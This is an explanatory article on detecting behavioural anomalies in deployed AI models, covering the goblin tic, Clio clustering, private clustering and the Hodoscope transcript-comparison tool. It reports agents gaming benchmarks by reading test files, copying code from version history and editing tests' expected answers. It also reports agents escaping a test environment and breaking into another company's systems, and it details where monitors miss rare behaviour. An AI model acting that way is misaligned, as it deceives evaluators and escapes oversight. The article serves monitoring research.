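# Detecting behavioural anomalies in deployed AI models without a written specification

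## What counts as an anomaly when no rule has been written

Companies that release AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reason to keep monitoring them after release, because earlier testing covers only a small part of what real users will do with them. Specification-based checks look for behaviour that someone described in advance, using a hard rule, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a rubric for a judge model, which is a second language model that rates the first one's answers. Unsupervised monitoring looks for behaviour that nobody described. It starts without labelled examples or a definition of bad behaviour, and searches for anomalies, meaning behaviour that differs from a chosen reference, or baseline. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a survey for the US standards agency NIST, found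 that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary were only beginning to form.

### The goblin habit

One well-documented example involves GPT-5.1, which OpenAI launched in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began investigating its verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the investigation. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found the habit through the researcher's hunch, not through a falling evaluation score or a spiking training metric. Even then, the company did not find the increases especially alarming.

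A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the creatures became easy to notice. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported three mentions of goblins in four messages, including the warning that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI looked again and broke the traffic down by the personality that users had selected. One option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as the average response under the other settings.

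That showed where the goblins appeared, but not why. The personality had its own reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

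The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions without that prompt rose in nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some rewarded outputs containing the tic became example answers for later training, making the model still more likely to produce it. A search of the example answers used for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many goblins and gremlins. Further searching identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words too, all of which a rule against the word "goblin" would have missed.

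How far such a habit spreads seems to depend on the prompt under which the model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins under a single system prompt, then tested them under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit appeared under almost every prompt; after training under some other prompts, it stayed largely confined to the training prompt. The full experiment covered four habits, 15 prompts and two models, for a total of 120 trained models. The further the model's internal state under the training prompt was from its default state, the less the habit spread, with correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. The comparison with ChatGPT is loose, because these models learned to mention goblins by copying examples, while ChatGPT learned to do so from rewards. Still, the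 results suggest that monitoring needs to cover more than the setting in which a behaviour began.

OpenAI only partly fixed the problem. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it launched without the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", an instruction quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). Users spotted the instruction within about a week of the launch, and the discussion that followed apparently prompted OpenAI to publish its account.

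### New, changed and bad

Counting "goblin" was easy once it was on the list. It was harder to notice that the word was worth counting, and the people who did happened to read the right conversations. Unsupervised methods are designed to find such patterns systematically, and what they can find depends on a distinction that the word "anomaly" tends to blur.

Behaviour is new if the baseline contains nothing like it, changed if the baseline contains it at a different rate or in different places, and bad if someone has good reason not to want it. The goblin habit was a change. Use of the word rose by 175%, which is only possible from a starting level above zero, so earlier models used it too. A detector built to flag answers unlike any seen before would have found little to flag. The total number of uses was odd, though a single "little goblin" in an answer could, as OpenAI put it, be harmless,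 even charming.

Whether the total was bad is a separate matter, and no count settles it. OpenAI allowed that some people find the goblins delightful. When its staff went through the other animals in the training data, they judged most uses of "frog" to be legitimate, which they could only do by looking at what each frog was for. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, turn this into a pair of measurements. For a phrase p and a set of N responses:

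- incidence = (number of responses containing p) / N
- unwarranted incidence = (number of responses containing p in which an annotator judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate) / N

Suppose a phrase occurs in 80 of 1,000 responses and annotators object to it in 20 of those 80. Its incidence is 8%, and its unwarranted incidence is 2%. A simple program can compute the incidence, but finding the unwarranted incidence takes someone who understands the context. Wu and colleagues want annotators to see examples of proper use as well as errors, and they want studies to report how often annotators disagree.

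A detector without a specification can show that behaviour is new or has changed, but a person has to decide whether it is bad. A judge model could make that decision too, but it would apply standards it picked up in training, and someone would have to decide whether those are the right ones. Users' preferences are not a reliable test either. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, after its standard evaluations and preference signals had failed to catch the problem.

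Comparing a model's behaviour with its own past detects only changes. The comparison will miss poor medical advice that the model has given since its first release, and it will flag improvements as readily as new faults.

### The steps the methods share

The methods differ a good deal in their machinery, but nearly all of them go through the same sequence.

1. Collect transcripts, the stored records of conversations or of an agent's runs, including any calls the agent made to outside tools.
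2. Represent each transcript in a form that a computer can compare. This may be a set of word counts, a short summary written by a language model, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together.
3. Choose a baseline, such as last month's traffic, the previous version of the model, or a rival model given the same prompts.
4. Compute a difference between the new transcripts and the baseline.
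5. Set a threshold above which the system raises an alarm, or sort the results so that reviewers read the strangest first.
6. Have a person review what comes out.

OpenAI's second investigation fits this outline fairly well. The transcripts were ChatGPT responses, the representation was a count of one word, the baseline was every personality other than Nerdy, and the difference was so large that no threshold was necessary. The outline doesn't cover how anyone would have chosen that word and that split without already suspecting that they mattered.

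Step 3 probably causes the most trouble. A baseline that already contains a habit makes the habit look normal. Someone comparing GPT-5.5 only with GPT-5.4 would have seen a further rise in goblins but missed most of what had happened. A baseline can also change without notice. Wu and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Xiaomi, on 25 September 2026, replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version less prone to repetition but kept the name programmers use to call it. A customer who sorted transcripts by model name would have mixed two models. Wu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to record the exact time of each response along with the model's name.

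Practitioners seem no surer about thresholds. At the workshops behind the NIST survey, participants asked whether anyone had established baselines and said that monitoring needs "deviation thresholds" to trigger a review. One attendee told Rao and colleagues that the plan after detecting an anomaly was unclear, which is a gap in step 6 that better statistics will not fill.

### Measuring a detector

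Embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose that each one contains only two. "Restart the router" becomes (0.9, 0.1), "reboot the modem" becomes (0.8, 0.2), and a remark about goblins in the wiring becomes (0.1, 0.9). The straight-line distance between the first two is 0.14, and between the first and the goblin remark it is 1.13. The two pieces of advice are close together even though the only word they share is "the".

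Suppose a detector scores ten replies by their distance from the average normal reply. The scores, from highest to lowest, are 1.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A person reads all ten and finds that only two are odd, the ones scoring 1.1 and 0.35.

With the threshold at 0.6, the detector flags two replies, one odd and one normal. It has flagged 1 of the 2 odd replies, a detection rate of 50%, and 1 of the 8 normal replies, a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Half of its alarms are correct, so its precision is 50%. With the threshold at 0.3, it flags five replies. The detection rate rises to 100%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 37.5% and precision drops to 40%.

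AUC measures the quality of the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random true case scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has two true cases and eight normal replies, which make 16 pairs. The true case at 1.1 scores above all eight normal replies and the one at 0.35 scores above five, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

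Precision depends on how common the true cases are, but the other measures don't necessarily. One reply in five was odd in this example, but the share may be tiny in real traffic, so even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms.

All these figures describe single replies, but the goblin habit was a difference between two sets of replies. A two-sample statistical test computes how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same source. A very low probability is a reason to think the sources differ, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters to anyone.

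### Who can run which method

Every step after the first depends on which transcripts a party can collect, and in this respect the parties are very unequal.

| Party | Transcripts within reach | Methods open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | All the traffic that it retains | All of them, including replaying real conversations through a version not yet released |
| Business customer | Conversations in its own product | Grouping, comparing and scoring its own traffic; fixed test prompts; replay once a new version is available |
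| Outside auditor | Answers to its own prompts | Fixed test prompts; comparing the answers or having a judge model read them |

The provider sees the most, but its records can be limited. By default, OpenAI keeps logs from businesses and programmers using its programming interface (API) for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and it can exempt approved customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the strictest arrangement, under which the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. This rules out methods that compare one month's transcripts with the next month's. Safety systems compatible with this arrangement have judged each interaction individually, and OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may only show across several. It was previewing a system meant to detect such risks.

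A business customer sees only part of the traffic, but can sometimes compare providers or versions. Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in its own traffic, and confirmed the trend from outside OpenAI. Arena gave the models no instruction to avoid these words, so it saw GPT-5.5 without the one OpenAI had added in Codex.

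Outsiders usually have what *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the outputs but cannot examine the model's internals. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026), Dylan Bowman used this kind of access to investigate the goblin habit. Bowman gave five GPT models several prompts, ten times each, including requests for a creature beginning with G and for a topic to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without the Codex instructions, none of GPT-5.5's 30 answers mentioned a goblin, excluding answers to a question that itself mentioned goblins. The older GPT-5.2 named a goblin in half of its answers to the creature question. Bowman took this as evidence against the idea that the habit came from training on human feedback. Soon afterwards, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal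 in training.

The test was sensible, and Bowman called it surface-level, but it was small and used the wrong prompts. If a habit appears in one in a hundred ordinary answers, a sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including it. The prompts also invited goblins, which made them a poor substitute for the tax, coding and plumbing questions where the goblins were out of place.

Auditors can ask for more, but they rarely get it on their own terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers who grant more access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Outside scrutiny was limited even after a serious incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI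 models. The only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days on seven agreed questions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much different resources help an auditor. More queries and a larger analysis model helped more than access to the internals when the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to the internals was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had swapped in a false answer. Both experiments used small classifiers trained for the purpose, so they are at best a rough guide to chatbots. But a shift in how often a word appears is also a gap between two averages, so an auditor looking for that sort of anomaly might do better to ask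 for more queries and a sample of real users' prompts than for access to the internals.

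## Grouping conversations by similarity

A model's provider has far too many transcripts to read, but it can sort them into groups of similar conversations and label each group. An analyst can then look through a few thousand labels and may notice one that nobody expected. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published its design, prompts and the tests they ran on it in *Clio*.

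### How Clio forms its groups

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics. Clio then processes the sample in five steps.

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it in at most two sentences. A typical question is what the user's overall request was. Anthropic calls each attribute collected this way a facet. Other facets are simple values, such as the language, the number of turns or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is.
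2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups, or clusters.
4. A larger model reads 50 answers picked at random from a cluster and 50 that lie just outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
5. The larger model gathers the clusters under broader headings, and those under broader ones still, until a few dozen remain at the top. Analysts browse the result as a tree or a map, which they can colour by another facet, such as the language.

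The k in k-means is the number of clusters, which the analyst chooses. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. Each round lowers the following total, or leaves it unchanged:

total = sum, over all points, of (distance from the point to its cluster's centre)²

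The three remarks used earlier to explain embeddings were router advice at (0.9, 0.1), modem advice at (0.8, 0.2) and a goblin remark at (0.1, 0.9). With k = 2, the best grouping puts the two pieces of advice in one cluster, centred at (0.85, 0.15), and the goblin remark in another. With k = 1, all three share a cluster centred at (0.6, 0.4), so the goblin remark is not separated from the technical advice. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even one unlike all the others.

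Tamkin and colleagues adjust the number of clusters, k, to the size of the sample, and k can reach many thousands. They keep the exact values secret because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

The question in step 1 probably matters more than k, because every later step uses only the answer to it. If the question is "What is the task?", a chat about a broken dishwasher is grouped with other household repairs, whatever the model replied. If it is "What did the assistant do?", the same chat may be grouped with conversations in which the assistant refused, apologised or needed several attempts. This step would probably have missed the goblin habit, because a two-sentence summary of plumbing advice is unlikely to mention that the model called the leak a goblin.

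### Accuracy and cost

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad categories and had Claude write 19,476 artificial transcripts to fit them, in 15 languages. Clio formed its clusters without seeing the categories, and Claude then matched each cluster to the closest one. With this method, 94% of the transcripts ended up in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set covering 18 harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the artificial transcripts worse.

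The result is good evidence that summarizing and grouping preserve a conversation's topic. It's weaker evidence that Clio can reveal something unexpected, because the researchers knew the categories in advance and each contained almost 1,000 transcripts on average. They report no test of whether an analyst would notice a few strange conversations hidden in ordinary traffic. When Clio also generated the top-level categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technical troubleshooting.

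Reviewers checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. The main failures were in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which left out some requests. Reviewers also checked the clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

The estimated cost of a run on 100,000 conversations was $48.81 at 2024 prices, assuming an average length of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The first step accounts for $45 of this, because a model has to read every conversation. Ten runs with different questions would cost less than $500, so a large provider has little financial reason to stop at one. Agents' transcripts can be much longer, which would raise the cost.

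### What Anthropic found with it

Clio's clearest success was finding a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's post announcing the tool, dates this to late September 2024.

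Another cluster led staff to accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, and a third case involved accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their format enough to evade simple text matching, but Clio could still group them because the summaries were similar in meaning. Authorised staff reviewed the conversations before Anthropic banned anyone.

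Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. The safety team used the results to refine its protections and act against some accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues don't name any harm that the team had failed to anticipate. In the months before the 2024 US election, the team also reviewed clusters of political conversations. This search was open-ended, but most of the election-related activity the team removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's written rules already banned.

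Later uses have focused more on measurement. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that Anthropic used Clio in 2025 to track which work people do with Claude, starting from about a million conversations over seven days. The company has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that 0.51% were about elections or voting. On Election Day, the share among US conversations was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). An alarm for fast-growing topics would have gone off, even though the election explained the increase.

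### Grouping by the model's conduct

Almost all of these findings concern what people were doing with Claude, such as running a spam network. The goblin habit, by contrast, was an anomaly in a model's own behaviour. Clio's method can also group conversations by the model's behaviour, but several parts of it need to change.

To group conversations by the assistant's behaviour, the summarizing model must be asked about that behaviour and allowed to describe it. The 2024 prompt told the model to avoid mentioning Claude or the chatbot. Its sample answers included a refusal and a repair that took several attempts, so summaries could still record some of the assistant's conduct, but mainly when it affected whether the user got what they wanted.

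The answers also need to leave out the subject of the conversation. "Gave plumbing advice with an odd metaphor" is likely to be grouped with other plumbing advice, whereas "used an odd metaphor" could be grouped with the same habit in tax and coding conversations.

The summarizing model also needs a way to report that nothing stood out. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. In a made-up example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that someone dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations. When minor criticisms are clustered, they look like widespread problems even if most of the conversations are fine.

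The labels can also exaggerate. Clio prompts Claude to describe harm specifically and slightly favours names that describe it, which helps analysts find real abuse but produces more false alarms. Claude may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy". The published accuracy figures don't show how often this happens, because they come from questions about topics. Anthropic acknowledges that the original study didn't validate questions about the model's behaviour.

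Some groups have tried such questions anyway. In 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts, but not the conversations themselves. The Oxford group examined Claude's behaviour alongside users' feelings. In its early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading descriptions.

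The researchers had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Outside researchers have no access to the underlying conversations, so they have little chance of catching such a mistake.

METR applied the method to agents' transcripts, using a sample from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sample spanned the release of a new Claude model to allow a before-and-after comparison. METR wanted to know how much time the agent saved people, but the same kind of sample could be used to look for changes in the agent's conduct. Anthropic has also studied the model's side of the conversation in its work on model welfare. According to the *Clio* entry in a third-party guide to the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, the company looked for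 clusters of conversations that drew positive, neutral or negative emotion from existing models.

Better questions can only help so much. Asking "Does the assistant push back on the user?" gives cleaner answers than asking "What did the assistant do?", but whoever writes the question has already decided that pushing back matters. As questions become more specific, the method turns into a check against a specification.

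### Behaviour too rare or too scattered

Suppose a model does something alarming in one conversation out of 100,000, and an analyst runs Clio on 100,000 conversations. The run will include about one example, and there is a 37% chance it will include none. If the clusters average 100 conversations, as in the cost estimate above, there will be 1,000 clusters, and the alarming conversation will be in a cluster with about 99 ordinary ones. The naming model reads 50 of those 100 summaries, so it misses the alarming one half the time. Even when it reads that summary, its instructions call for a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two.

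K-means is unlikely to give this conversation its own cluster, because it can reduce the total squared distance more by dividing routine conversations more finely. In the two-number example, moving a spare centre onto the goblin remark would cut the total by about 1.1. Using that centre to split a group of 1,000 routine conversations would cut it by 10, even if their average squared distance fell by only 0.01.

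A bigger run would help somewhat. Ten million conversations would contain about 100 examples, enough for a cluster of average size, and would cost about $4,900 at the same rate. But keeping the average cluster size at 100 conversations would mean 100,000 clusters, and someone would have to find the right label among them.

Common behaviour can also go unnoticed if it is spread across topics. A verbal tic that occurs in one out of 100 conversations, whatever the subject, would appear 1,000 times in the smaller run. If the clusters follow topics, each would contain about one instance, so the tic would be hardly any easier to see than the alarming behaviour, despite being 1,000 times as common. Spam networks are easier to catch because their conversations resemble one another.

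Privacy rules make rare behaviours even harder to find. In ordinary research runs, Anthropic discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, so that a label cannot expose an individual. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a run would need about five million conversations to keep a cluster of the one-in-100,000 behaviour, even if the clustering grouped every instance correctly. The minimum number of accounts would also remove a cluster that came entirely from one person, however many conversations it contained.

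For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues drop these minimums, along with the final check that removes clusters containing private information. A few authorised staff can then trace results back to accounts. Dropping the minimums saves small clusters from deletion, but it doesn't help a lone conversation form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

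In the 2026 election study, requests that broke Anthropic's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, which would be about five in a sample of 250,000. Asking a fixed question about every conversation can count those five, but they are unlikely to form a cluster that anyone notices. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and open-ended clusters to see what each category contains. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a change in a cluster's size may not reflect a change in the conversations.

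### Privacy at the expense of detail

Before releasing data from the 2026 studies, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They could not, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive wording in its description. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and make descriptions less likely to repeat unusual phrases. Both changes make sense for published research, but they would remove small clusters and odd wording, which are among the most useful clues for someone looking for anomalies.

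Clio's protections also come without a mathematical guarantee, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed on a local copy that they can fail. An alternative is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the published result. For any possible result, and for two datasets that differ by one conversation:

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

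Here δ is a small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a result that has a 1% chance of appearing if the conversation is left out has at most a 2.7% chance if it is included. A behaviour found in only one conversation therefore can't reliably produce a visible result, however serious it is.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a clustering system with this guarantee, at Google. Clio's code was not public, so they first made a simplified version for comparison that summarizes conversations, embeds the summaries, groups them by k-means and describes the groups. Urania adds random noise when it computes the cluster centres and sizes. A model then tags sampled conversations with keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and writes each cluster's description from only the most frequent keywords.

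On a public collection of chatbot conversations, the loosest setting produced about 3,700 clusters and captured 72% of the topics found by the simplified Clio. The strictest produced about 300 clusters and captured 8%. The loosest setting offers little protection, since its ε of 10 for the clustering step alone allows a factor of about 22,000. Tightening that setting slightly removed only 11% of the clusters but reduced topic coverage from 72% to 46%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which.

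A judge model still preferred the private descriptions to the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Descriptions built from common keywords may well be more concise, but a reader can't tell from them what is missing.

Google uses a more limited system in Recorder, its speech transcription app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a model that runs on sealed hardware and sorts transcripts from consenting users into set categories, such as reminders or business meetings. Google receives only noisy totals, with an ε of 1 covering everything a single user contributes. A similar model can rate the accuracy of the app's summaries, which examines an AI system's behaviour, but only on a question Google has already chosen. As of October 2025, private clustering was still future work.

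## Comparing one group of transcripts with another

Clustering can leave an analyst with thousands of labels and little idea which to read first. Comparing the transcripts with a second set helps them choose. If one model does something in one of every six actions and other models hardly ever do it, the behaviour is worth examining. A search for rare events within that model's transcripts would miss it because it is common there.

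Assessors for *AgentSpy* (2026) reviewed agents' runs on 88 tasks and found that in six of them an agent had read the benchmark's own test files, in one case before writing its solution. The same model, deepseek-v4-flash, did this in all six. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) built a monitoring tool on the assumption that misbehaviour is often unevenly spread across models in this way.

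### How Hodoscope works

Hodoscope needs at least two groups of agent transcripts, for example from several models on one benchmark or from one model on two sets of tasks. It processes them in seven steps.

1. It splits each transcript into single actions. An action is one tool call together with the response that came back.
2. A language model summarizes each action in two lines of about ten words. The first line describes what the agent did and the second why it seems to have done it.
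3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers.
4. An algorithm called t-SNE places the embeddings on a flat map, with similar actions close together. Smaller groups get extra copies of their points at this stage, so that the largest group doesn't dictate the layout.
5. The program estimates each group's density across the map, which is high where the group's actions crowd together.
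6. From each group's density it subtracts the average density of the other groups.
7. It colours the map by the result and suggests an order in which to read the actions.

The summaries in step 2 leave out the names of files, libraries and projects, so actions group by purpose instead of by project. For example, reading twenty lines of one program looks the same as reading twenty lines of another. Zhong and colleagues tuned the summary prompt on 19 hand-picked actions until similar ones ended up close together. The prompt also includes a warning against repeating rare nouns from the tool's response.

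To estimate density, the program puts a small bell-shaped bump on every action, adds up the bumps and divides by the number of actions in the group. The division makes a group of 940 actions comparable with one of 17,563. For a group g and a point p on the map, with K groups in total:

density difference = (density of g at p) − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) / (K − 1)

Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05 at some point on the map. The first model's difference is 0.30 − (0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.25, so the point is red when the analyst selects that model. The second model's difference is 0.05 − (0.30 + 0.05)/2 = −0.125, so the point is blue when the analyst selects the second model.

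Subtracting the average of the other models can still reveal a fault that has spread to more than one model. If three models have densities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0, the first gets a difference of 0.15. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which compares how often features of the text occur, instead subtracts the highest rate among the other groups. That would give the first model zero here, so the rule isolates what is unique to one model but would miss a shortcut that two models share.

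The reading order balances distinctiveness against variety. The first action is the one with the largest density difference. After that, each remaining action gets a score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already chosen

The weight rises with the density difference, up to 1. Actions that are no more typical of this group than of the others get a weight of at most 0.1. If the reviewer has just read a suspicious action, a near-copy with weight 1 at a distance of 0.1 scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, while a less distinctive action with weight 0.5 at a distance of 2 scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the reviewer reads the second one next. The reviewer therefore sees a range of odd behaviours early on instead of twenty instances of the same one.

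### One discovery and two rediscoveries

Zhong and colleagues ran the tool on 63,703 actions from three coding benchmarks. In Commit0, one of the three, an agent has to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a real software project. But the makers left the project's version history in place, and it still contained the original code. When they compared 15 models, Zhong and colleagues found that a cluster of commands for browsing that history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The model had been finding the original code and copying it back.

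After Zhong and colleagues reported the flaw, the maintainers removed the history and scored the models again. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, the four smaller drops are two tasks each and could partly be luck. MiniMax-M2.5's loss of five tasks is harder to explain by chance, especially since its running time also changed.

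The other two cases were already known. ImpossibleBench gives agents tasks with no honest solution, so any agent that passes has cheated. Comparing GPT-5's transcripts on these tasks with its transcripts on the original ones produced clusters peculiar to the impossible tasks. These included editing the tests' expected answers, adding code for special cases, and storing hidden information so that a repeated call would return the result a test required. On SWE-bench, where agents fix known bugs, an outdated set-up had exposed future fixes to the model iQuest-Coder-V1. Only 79 of its 4,006 actions used the command for listing past changes, but they formed a visible cluster. A judge model shown one such action had passed it as routine.

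Zhong and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves, taking under ten minutes and no more than 12 actions per case. They describe the rediscoveries as blind, but two of the three had co-written ImpossibleBench and knew well what cheating on it looks like. Commit0 is better evidence because nobody had reported that flaw. However, the trick of reading the version history was already familiar from SWE-bench, which must have made the cluster easier to recognise. The reviewers might have dismissed a stranger form of misbehaviour even if it had been just as red on the map.

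### How much reading it saves

Zhong and colleagues measured the effort by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case. They used a fixed rule, such as "edits a test file", to decide which actions counted as confirmed cases. The figures are averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
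|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, cheaper models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN clustering | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The bottom row depends almost entirely on how common the misbehaviour was. It made up 17.3%, 1.1% and 3.3% of the actions in the three target groups, and dividing 1 by each share gives roughly 6, 91 and 30. On Commit0, someone reading actions at random would have found the exploit by about the sixth, so the tool saved them five actions of reading.

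The method in the second row still favours crowded parts of the map but ignores the other groups. It does about as well as the full method on two of the three benchmarks, which weakens the case for comparing groups. Misbehaviour on those two was common enough to find by reading a group's most typical actions. Comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, and the figure of 62 there is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 72 across the ten runs. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, probably because the raw text of an action is full of project-specific vocabulary.

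HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, did worse even though Zhong and colleagues used the right answers to choose its settings. They fitted it to the other groups and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they matched any cluster. One-off oddities can rank as high as habits under this method. Hodoscope also requires the target group to have many similar actions, so one-offs rank lower.

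The counts make the method look slightly better than it is. They cover only the group known to contain the misbehaviour, whereas a reviewer of Commit0 starts with 15 models and doesn't know which to examine. They also stop at the first case. On ImpossibleBench, an average of 1.2 of the first 20 actions were confirmed cases, so a reviewer who misread one might find no others and give up. Summaries and embeddings for the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35, so the limit is likely to be reviewers' attention rather than money.

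### Choosing the baseline

Comparing groups of transcripts can't reveal anomalies that all the groups share. Dar (2026) measured how many errors agents had in common in *Taxi*, a report from the security company Rival. Four agents built on different models judged the same 2,737 security warnings as real or false. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if each had erred independently at its own rate. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single project whose answer key may be faulty, but without that project the count was still 309, against an expected 65. Comparing the four agents' verdicts would reveal none of these errors, because all four gave the same wrong answer.

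An older version of the same model is the obvious baseline for a new release, but comparing the two misses any fault they share. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) tracked how Claude models treat the tests that programmers write alongside code. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all dropped the tests from Rust files, so comparing 4.1 or 4.5 with its predecessor would not have revealed the fault. It would have surfaced only with Opus 4.6, which kept all 28 tests, and then as an improvement in the new model. The method would have worked best on the smaller Haiku models, whose behaviour changed with each version: version 3 kept every test in Python files, version 3.5 kept none, and version 4.5 kept them all.

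Comparing a model with other companies' models can expose a long-standing fault, provided those models don't share it. Models from the same family are a poor choice. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on 23 habits, such as whether an agent asks the user questions before answering. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, the average pair of models scored 0.80, but pairs within the GPT-5.6 family averaged 0.93. Not every family is so similar, since pairs of Claude models averaged only 0.77.

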